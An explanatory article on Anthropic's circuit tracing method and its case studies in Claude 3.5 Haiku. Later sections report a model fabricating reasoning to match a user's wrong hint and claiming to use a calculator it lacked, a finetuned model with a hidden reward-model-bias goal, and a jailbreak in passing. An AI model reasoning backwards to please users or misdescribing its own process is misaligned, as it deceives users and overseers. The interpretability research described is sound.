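# Anthropic's Circuit Tracing: Attribution Graphs and the "Biology" of Language Models

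## How an attribution graph is built

Circuit tracing is a method for following, step by step, how a language model turns a prompt into an output. Anthropic published it on 27 March 2025 in two papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method and applies it mostly to a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. For each prompt, the method produces a diagram called an attribution graph. Its points are mostly concepts active inside the model, and its arrows show how strongly each one influenced the next and, in the end, the output.

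The comparison with biology rests on a similarity between evolution and training. Evolution has produced intricate organisms from simple principles, and simple training algorithms designed by people produce mechanisms that nobody designed. Lindsey and colleagues liken their tool to a microscope and the concepts it picks out to cells, though they warn that a cell is well defined and their own unit is still fuzzy. Anthropic's public announcement, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), also takes neuroscience as a model. The analogy also fits the kind of result they report. Lindsey and colleagues offer case studies as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in a certain context, and do not claim that it operates elsewhere.

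### Neurons, features and transcoders

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and puts out one new token at a time. The models in question are transformers. At each token position a transformer carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token (its embedding) and then passes through a stack of layers. Most layers have two parts. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron") processes each position separately, using neurons. Both parts add their output to the stream and leave what was there in place:

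stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model added to it, and circuit tracing relies on this fact throughout. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Neurons are poor units for explaining a model's computation because most are polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and therefore spreads each concept across many of them. Researchers use sparse dictionary learning to try to separate the concepts. They train an auxiliary network with far more units than the vector it describes has dimensions, often 32 times as many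 or more according to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*. They also penalise the network for having many units active at once. These units are called features. Each is active on few inputs, and many match a concept that a person can name.

The most common dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, reconstructs the model's activity at one place. This gives an inventory of what the model represents there, but that isn't enough to trace a computation. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain why in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. One can measure the connection on a given input, but the measurement applies only to that input. For example, an experiment might show that a feature for Polish surnames switched on a later feature, without showing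 whether English surnames would have done the same.

Their remedy was the transcoder, which other researchers had proposed and not explored. A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation, nonlinearity included. Every feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it activates, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream in proportion to that activation. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a later one is then

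activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

Only the first factor changes with the prompt. In a blind comparison on a model with 410 million parameters, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 random transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder, so switching to transcoders did not seem to make features harder to interpret. They then built circuits by working backwards from a chosen feature and keeping only the largest contributors at each step. Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially the same, but they use a different kind of transcoder, account explicitly for its errors, and decide what to prune by looking at the whole graph at once.

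### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder replaces one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The design goes back to an earlier Anthropic research note by Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Write x_ℓ for the residual stream that the features at layer ℓ read, and E_ℓ for that layer's encoder matrix. The feature activations are

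a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where JumpReLU passes a number through unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. The CLT's estimate ŷ_ℓ of the true MLP output y_ℓ sums the contributions of all features up to that layer, with a separate decoder matrix D for each pair of layers:

ŷ_ℓ = D_{1→ℓ} a_1 + D_{2→ℓ} a_2 + … + D_{ℓ→ℓ} a_ℓ

Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

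sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖d_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i})

Here d_{ℓ,i} is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer ℓ, and the researchers choose the constants λ and c. Because tanh levels off at 1, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Neither loss contains any human concept, and people interpret the features afterwards.

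Letting features write to several layers reduces the number of duplicate features in the graph. In many models the residual stream grows exponentially in size from layer to layer, so old information fades unless later layers write it again at larger scale. Per-layer transcoders learn a new feature for each rewriting. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed into features at layer 1. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, partly attribute graphs with hundreds of nodes to such duplicates. However, if the original model does build up "Copenhagen" over several layers, the CLT hides that process by replacing it with a single step.

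Training a CLT also takes a lot of compute. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count L encoders and L(L+1)/2 decoders for a model with L layers, so the number of parameters grows with L². The 18-layer research model has no MLP in its first layer, which leaves 17 encoders and, by this formula, 153 decoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for Google's open 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Their own CLTs ranged from 300,000 features to 10 million for the 18-layer model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. An average of 88 features were active per token in the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, and 235 in the largest for Haiku.

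The later steps do not require the CLT. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) runs them on the open Qwen-3 models with per-layer transcoders, which take less compute.

### The replacement model, made local

The replacement model is the original model with a trained CLT's reconstructions in place of its MLP layers. Its attention layers run as usual. Small errors at one layer feed into the next and compound. Even with the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the test prompts, which makes it too inaccurate a copy to explain a particular answer.

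For each prompt, the researchers build a closer copy of the original model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, the weights that set how much each position draws on each earlier one. They also record the denominators that the normalization steps use to keep the residual stream's scale in check, and they hold both sets of numbers fixed. At every layer and token position, they take the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction and add it back to the reconstruction as a constant. The local replacement model then reproduces the original's activations and output scores exactly on that prompt.

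The exactness is built in by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work alike. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for whether the copy reaches its outputs by the same steps as the original, and they test this by perturbing both models.

Freezing the attention patterns and normalization denominators makes the steps that use them linear. Computing an attention pattern is nonlinear, but once the pattern is fixed, moving content along it is just multiplication by fixed matrices. Dividing by a fixed denominator is just scaling. Since the CLT has already replaced the MLP neurons, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold inside each feature. A feature's pre-activation, the value just before the threshold, is therefore a sum of contributions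 from earlier parts of the graph.

The drawback, as Barez and colleagues point out, is that the graph describes the model's computation given its attention patterns but doesn't analyse the patterns themselves. A few months after the first papers, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the graphs to account for attention.

### Nodes and edges

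Ameisen and colleagues introduce the graph with an acronym for a fictional organisation. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model continues with "DAG". The graph for this prompt has nodes for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, for each active feature at each token position, and for the candidate output tokens. It also has error nodes, which represent the activity the CLT failed to reconstruct. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a path traced back to one ends there. For the output nodes, Hanna and Ameisen take the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

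An edge from a source feature s to a target t has the value

A_{s→t} = a_s × w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the weight between the two in the local replacement model. The weight adds up every linear route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads that carry information to another position. In symbols,

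w_{s→t} = Σ_ℓ d_{s,ℓ}ᵀ J_{ℓ→t} e_t

with ℓ running over the layers from the source's own up to the one just below the target. Here d_{s,ℓ} is what the source writes at layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J_{ℓ→t} is the matrix for the frozen routes between them. An embedding or error node has no activation to multiply by, so its whole vector takes the place of the decoder vectors. In practice one backward pass through the model, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives all the edges into one target. Hanna and Ameisen report that a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters.

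The pre-activation of a feature is the sum of its incoming edges, h_t = Σ_s A_{s→t}. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Two source features and an error node feed a target:

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 71% |
| Feature 2 | 1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 21% |
| Error node | – | – | 0.1 | 7% |

The edge weights add up to 0.8, which is the target's pre-activation. If the target's threshold is below 0.8, its activation is also 0.8. The last column is for the next step.

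### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes that most affect the output. A node can affect the output directly or through a long chain of other nodes, and the calculation has to count both.

For each target they take the absolute values of its incoming edges and divide by their total. In the example the total is 1.4, which gives the shares in the table. The signs disappear here: Feature 2 holds the target down, and it still gets credit for 21% of the influence. The shares for the whole graph go into a matrix, with a row for each target and a column for each source. From this point A means that matrix and no longer the raw edges. A holds the influence of single steps, A² that of two-step paths, and so on, so the influence over paths of every length is

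B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A node's score is its entry in the row of B for the output token, or an average over several output tokens weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the invented example has one output token, which gets 60% of its input from the target and 40% directly from Feature 1. Feature 1 then scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.71, or about 0.83. The target scores 0.6, Feature 2 about 0.13 and the error node about 0.04. The default is to keep the smallest set of top nodes that holds 80% of the total score. Feature 1 has 52% of the total, and Feature 1 and the target together have 89%, so only those two stay.

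A second pass prunes edges. Each edge's score is its share times the influence of the node it points to, and the pass keeps the edges that account for 98% of the total score. Ameisen and colleagues call both thresholds arbitrary; they picked them by hand to get graphs of manageable size. The node threshold greatly affects that size. For another made-up acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, the default 80% left 55, and 70% left 27. The default settings typically reduce the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold.

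### Labels and supernodes

The remaining work is mostly manual. Researchers label a feature by looking at the passages of text that strongly activate it, the output tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph. Features in early layers tend to respond to particular words, and those in late layers tend to promote particular words. The ones in between are more abstract and harder to label. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable.

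The researchers then merge features with similar roles into supernodes. In the acronym graph, three features are active on "Digital", each responding to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features feed the same later nodes, so the researchers merge them into one supernode. The supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to another that promotes the word's first letter in the correct position in the acronym, and these lead to one labelled "say DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it acts mainly on attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

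Some merging is unavoidable because the CLT divides concepts more finely than people do. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They acknowledge that the merging is also subjective. They tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered the groupings they needed. One supernode in a graph about Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to "synergy" than to his name. Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours per graph, even for prompts of only tens of words. As a partial safeguard, Lindsey and colleagues settled their labels and groupings before they measured the results of any intervention.

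### Interventions

A finished graph describes the local replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change the activity of a supernode in the original model and check whether later features and the output shift as the graph predicts.

To change the activation of a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching. They choose a range of layers and a new activation for the feature, often its old value times −1. They calculate once what the MLP outputs in that range would be after the change, and clamp them to those values. Then they run the original model onward from the last layer of the range, with attention patterns still fixed. Nothing inside the range can react to the change, but the model's own MLP layers respond freely beyond it. Simply adding the change to the stream at every layer the feature writes to could count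 the same effect twice, because what happens at layer 3 in the original model may be a consequence of what happened at layer 2. A looser variant, iterative patching, also recomputes the features inside the range, but errors can cascade.

Because of the clamping, part of the test cannot fail. If the graph shows feature A directly exciting feature B, and B lies within the patched range, then suppressing A lowers B's input by simple arithmetic. The test is informative only about effects further along, such as whether B excites C and C promotes a word. In the acronym case, suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the later supernode "say DA_", as expected from the graph.

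For each supernode in the acronym test, the researchers also picked the end layer that produced the largest effect on the output. They often had to push features to negative values because setting them to zero changed too little. Suppressing the one-feature supernode "say _A" at −1 times its normal value barely changed the output, and it took −5 times to produce a visible effect. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism, so a stronger push has to make up for the rest. Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the words the model produces, because those are easy to interpret and the clamping does not guarantee them.

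## What the graphs showed in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced ten kinds of behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested the main graphs with interventions. Most of the findings each rest on one prompt or a few closely related ones.

### A capital in two steps

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", assigning it a probability of 98%. A person would probably reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A model might instead produce the same answer because it memorized the ending of a similar sentence in training.

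The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas, along with some input from features for "state", activated a group of features about Texas. Features for "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capital cities in general. Both groups raised the score of "Austin", partly directly and partly through features specific to saying "Austin". Another edge ran directly from Dallas to these "say Austin" features, as one would expect from memorization.

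The researchers then suppressed one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features deactivated the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states (Albany 34%, Sacramento 33%). When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model produced words that were not capitals.

A stricter test replaced the intermediate step. The researchers collected the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, activated them on the Dallas prompt and suppressed the Texas features. The model answered "Sacramento". They repeated this with four other places, and Lindsey and colleagues report these results:

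| Features put in place of Texas | City in the matching prompt | Strength | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

The three replacements that needed the stronger push are not US states, and the researchers suspect their features fit less naturally into a circuit that was processing a state. The swaps are good evidence that the middle step can determine the answer. They don't measure how much the shortcut contributes on an ordinary run, because the researchers set the Texas features to −2 times their normal value, and a change that strong could override the shortcut.

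A medical prompt produced a graph of similar shape. A pregnant patient's symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous blood-pressure disorder that the prompt never named, and these features led the model to suggest asking about visual disturbances. Suppressing them made the model suggest asking about decreased appetite instead, which fits gallbladder disorders, whose features had also been active in the graph.

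The researchers also asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They could separately replace the features representing "small", "opposite" and the language, and the answer changed to match. English still seemed to be the default output language, and the step from "opposite" to "large" appeared to run through attention patterns, which the graph does not explain.

### Planning a rhyme

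The researchers gave Haiku the opening of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Because the model produces one token at a time, it could have written most of the line without planning the ending and chosen a rhyme only at the last word. According to Anthropic, the researchers expected this and had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead.

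In the graph for "rabbit", however, some of the most important features were active on the line break, before the second line began. Features on the word "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it", which in turn activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". These candidate features then activated features at the end of the second line that promote "rabbit". The candidate features seem to be the same ones that respond to these words in ordinary text, rather than features used only for planning.

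With the line fixed up to "His hunger was like a starving", suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break gave "habit" a 95% chance of coming next. Replacing the rhyme features with ones for an "ee" sound made "chimpanzee" the most likely next word, at 42%. The researchers also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and activating a feature for "green" at one token after another. This affected the last word only at the line break.

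A planned ending should also affect the words before it. In a second graph, which traced the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons that begin "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and let the model continue from "His hunger was", it wrote "a powerful habit".

Results were less clear-cut when the model wrote the whole second line from scratch, with 500 samples for each condition. Without intervention, lines ended in "habit" 34% of the time, in "it" 34% and in "rabbit" 22%. Injecting "green" while suppressing both "rabbit" and "habit" made "green" the last word in 73% of lines. Suppressing only "rabbit" cut that word to 2%, but "habit" also fell, to 26%, while "it" rose to 44%, which suggests that "habit" does not simply take over when "rabbit" is suppressed.

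Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In one poem about clouds and rain, it wrote about a "timid hare" instead of a rabbit. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may lack features for the other planned words, or Haiku may not always plan, and the graphs do not show which.

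### Declining to answer

A model trained to continue text tends to guess when it lacks a fact. Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball", although Michael Batkin is an invented name. When the researchers asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologized and said it could find no record of him. They attribute the difference to finetuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they looked for the circuit responsible.

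"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" traced the features that led to the first word of the apology. Features that respond to the chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features directly, so declining appears to be the default whenever a user asks something. A group of "unknown name" features, which also seemed to be on by default for any name, strengthened this effect. Sports features promoted the names of sports, but more weakly.

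When the same question was about Michael Jordan, features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, and all of these switched off the default by suppressing the "can't answer" group. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown entities using sparse autoencoders. The graphs also showed what activates those features and which other features they affect.

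As this account predicts, activating the "known answer" features made the model guess about Batkin, with chess the most likely guess at 51%. Suppressing the same features for Jordan sometimes produced words of uncertainty such as "Underspecified". Activating the "unknown name" features should have made the model decline to answer about Jordan, but even at a strength of 20 it still gave "Basketball" a probability of 99%. The researchers could not get a refusal this way before the model's output broke down. As in the acronym test, the successful interventions had to be strong, here with multiples of 5 to 20.

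The circuit may also explain one real error. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, it said it could not confidently name any. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson. Strongly suppressing these features for Karpathy made Haiku apologize instead of naming a paper, and strongly activating them for Batson made it invent a book, "The Batson Principle".

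Haiku probably recognized Karpathy's name, which was enough to weaken its default of declining to answer even though it didn't know the title of a paper he had written. The researchers leave open whether the circuit tracks what the model knows or only how familiar a name is. The Karpathy error suggests that it tracks familiarity, at least for that question.

### Refusing a harmful request

Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for using them together, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Neither word is alarming alone, so the model has to connect them.

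The researchers traced the word "I", with which Haiku usually begins a refusal. The words for the two chemicals activated features for the danger of mixing them. These activated more general "harmful request" features, then features for refusing, then features for saying "I". A separate group of features for warning the user was also active, but the features for the assistant role and for refusal inhibited it.

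Suppressing different parts of this circuit had different effects:

- Without the features for the specific danger, the model wrote the advertisement. It did add a warning eventually, since the researchers had not suppressed anything on the words of its own response.
- Without the general "harmful request" features, it wrote something closer to a public safety announcement.
- Without the features for the chat format, it began at once with a warning in capital letters. This fits the graph, in which those features help to hold the warning down.

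To study refusals beyond a single prompt, the researchers also estimated which features tend to drive one another across many texts, and compared the result with graphs for 200 harmful prompts from a public test set. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, fed into general "harmful request" features. The specific features respond mostly to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, while the general ones respond mostly to inappropriate requests in chats. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text also contained very few refusal features.

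Lindsey and colleagues infer that the model learns about many separate harms in pretraining and that finetuning then links them into a general concept of a harmful request. The inference is plausible but indirect, since it relies on where features are active rather than on observing the connections form. The refusal features also fell loosely into several groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single switch between answering and refusing.

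In a related study of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusal training), the harmful-request features became strongly active only after the model had started to answer.

### Adding two numbers

Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" by using several parallel paths, rather than by recalling a memorized sum or following the method taught in schools. In the graph, one path worked out the last digit, others estimated the size of the answer, and their results combined to give 95. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for that pair of endings, which activated features for sums ending in 5. On the roughest path, a feature for "about 36 plus about 60" led to one for sums near 92.

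The researchers call the features for particular pairs lookup-table features, and there is a mathematical reason for them. Before its threshold, a feature's value is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, or f(a) + g(b). Suppose that one feature had to detect every pair that adds up to 5. It would have to be active for 1+4 and for 2+3. However,

[f(1) + g(4)] + [f(2) + g(3)] = [f(1) + g(3)] + [f(2) + g(4)]

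If both terms on the left exceed the threshold, at least one on the right must too, so the feature would also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. So no feature can go from two numbers to their sum in one step, and an earlier step has to detect particular pairs.

Intervening on one path mostly left the other unchanged. Suppressing the features for an ending of 6 left the rough estimate largely intact and changed the answer to 98, as though the model had added final digits of 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for an ending of 9 should have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into how neatly 98 fits this explanation.

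The same lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Working only from examples of text, they had first labeled a feature for 6 plus 9 as one for sums ending in 5. They corrected the label after plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100.

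When asked how it had found the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 in this longer conversation and found the same parallel paths as before. The model's explanation need not match its method, because it learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote and learned to add through a separate process.

### Working backwards from a hint

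The mismatch can also occur in reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The researchers asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The cosine is about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the user's 4.

The graph showed that the model got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. Suppressing either input moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the hint to 1, 2 or 3, the model changed the cosine it claimed, and its answer matched the hint each time. In an easier version, which replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, the graph contained a real square-root step, and the model reached 4 regardless of the hint.

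Without a hint, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the researchers found no sign of a calculation in the graph. The lack of a visible calculation is weaker evidence, because one could have occurred without appearing in the graph. The researchers also did not find out why the model used the hint, since that choice probably depends on attention, which the graphs do not explain. They had chosen these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, which made the task easier than checking a model's reasoning without one.

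### A model with a hidden goal

The last case is a version of Haiku that Marks and colleagues had trained to have a secret aim. They finetuned it on invented documents about a study of reward models, which score responses during training. According to the documents, reward models have odd biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to act on some of these biases and penalized it for mentioning them. The model began to act on others too, without being trained to.

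Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder for this model on pretraining-style text, including the invented documents but no chats. In that kind of text, one feature was active almost only in passages about the fictional study, but it was also active in all 100 of the short chats they tried. When they removed the chat format and kept the words, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. Poems were the subject of one of the biases. Finetuning seems to have tied the idea of reward-model biases to the assistant role.

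The model sometimes added a verse about the poem after writing one, though nobody had directly trained it to. Suppressing this feature and several related ones cut the chance of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. When the model was asked about law schools, the same intervention reduced advice to call emergency services from 42% to 6% of 50 samples, and encouragement to vote from 56% to none.

The chocolate example fit this pattern less well. The model had been trained directly to recommend chocolate, and most of the influence on that answer came from ordinary recipe features, such as those for herbs, without passing through the bias features. Suppressing the bias features could still change the model's suggested soup ingredient from chocolate to vegetables. Direct training had apparently created a tendency to recommend chocolate that was separate from the general aim. The researchers already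 knew about that aim, so the study shows how it operates but not that the method would have uncovered it.

### From single prompts to general claims

Lindsey and colleagues chose these existence proofs from the roughly one in four prompts for which the graphs gave a satisfying account. Even the tests on larger sets don't establish how common the mechanisms are. The 70% figure for poems measures how often Haiku ended a line with a word the researchers had injected, and it might plan its own rhymes more or less often. The discovery of planned words in about half the poems is closer to a measure of how often Haiku plans, but it depends on which words the transcoder has features for.

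## How well the graphs match the model, and what they miss

A case study tests one graph at a time, so Ameisen and colleagues also measured how reliable the method is across sets of prompts.

### Measurements across prompts

The hardest test runs the replacement model without any error correction. In this test, its predictions matched those of the 18-layer model 50% of the time. Agreement on ordinary text is probably higher, because the test excluded easy tokens and used only those that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. An outside replication, Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, reached 59% token accuracy with its best CLT.

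Neither percentage applies to Haiku. Its largest CLT had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's, so the Haiku case studies use the less accurate CLT.

In the graphs, error nodes fill these gaps, and two scores measure how much a graph depends on them. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes.

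Suppose a path has five steps and each step gets 10% of its input from errors. Completeness is 0.9, but replacement is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Errors therefore lower the replacement score much more when paths are long. In a graph for "Examiner interviews are available via telephone", a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders scored almost the same for completeness, 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. Their paths tend to be longer. On a prompt about capitals, the average path had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the CLT.

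Pruning lowers the scores further, because the removed nodes count as errors. One acronym graph had a completeness of 0.70 at the default settings. Ameisen and colleagues did not score the simplified diagrams they drew by hand. These diagrams deliberately leave out dull but necessary parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

Both scores are calculated from the graph itself. To compare the graph with the original model, the researchers ablated each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts by setting its activity to zero, then measured the effect on later features. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, where 1 would mean that the graph ranked all the effects correctly. This is a good result, but the comparison used absolute values, so it didn't test whether the graph correctly showed which features excite others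 and which suppress them. Each ablation also clamped the MLP outputs over three layers, and within that range direct effects match the graph almost automatically.

In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the resulting shifts. One layer later, the shifts pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The normalized squared error was about 0.4. Over further layers the errors compounded, and the sizes of the shifts diverged more than their directions. The researchers suspect this happens because the local replacement model holds the normalization step fixed. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on this test even though they reconstruct the model's activity better, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that a CLT has captured the right mechanism.

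*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found a similar buildup of errors in an image model. Performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only late layers, but fell when they replaced every layer.

### The same output by different steps

A CLT learns to reproduce the output of each MLP layer, but its training doesn't require it to follow the same steps as the model. In the per-layer graph for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds then reinforce each other over the following layers. The CLT graph omits this interaction as well as the repeated features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

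*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong that also became an ICML 2026 paper, argues that training rewards such shortcuts. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features formed a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph from this CLT would show one step where the network takes two. Per-layer transcoders, which cannot write to later layers' outputs, kept both steps.

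The incentive comes from the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined together:

‖d‖ = √(‖d₁‖² + ‖d₂‖² + … + ‖d_N‖²)

If a feature writes equally strongly to N layers, the length of its concatenated decoder vector grows only as √N. The sparsity penalty for writing to four layers is therefore at most twice the penalty for writing to one, while four separate features would incur four times the penalty. The penalty is often lowest when a single feature detects something early and writes its consequences to all later layers.

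Real models showed signs of the same bias. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching setup had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from the CLT's first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

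The two tools also gave different accounts of how Gemma recites the MIT software license, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented license. The researchers could not find these features in the CLT graph, which made the recitation look like pure memorization.

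Nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma, and the researchers concede that the per-layer transcoders might be the ones showing structure that the model doesn't have. Readers on LessWrong raised other objections. One argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and asked for a test of that in the toy network. Another thought the license example showed only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers replied that their point was that the CLT misses features in the middle layers. A third reader had trained CLTs for Qwen 3 with the fix the researchers considered most promising, which penalizes each decoder vector separately. It made little difference to how active features were spread across layers. This counts somewhat against the explanation based on the penalty, though the trial was informal.

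Switching to per-layer transcoders does not remove the problem. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder on a one-layer network that takes the absolute value of each input number separately. Normally the transcoder learned the right solution, with one feature for the positive side of each input and one for the negative side. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that activated on this point and produced the whole answer at once. The original network has no such mechanism, but the sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three.

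Olah's partial remedy uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network each output depends only on its own input, but the memorizing feature makes the three outputs seem to depend on one another. Penalizing differences between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the memorizing feature, though some other features remained slightly off. Olah calls the work very preliminary. He also notes that transcoders can differ only so much from the model's computation, because each has to predict the model's true output after a single nonlinear step.

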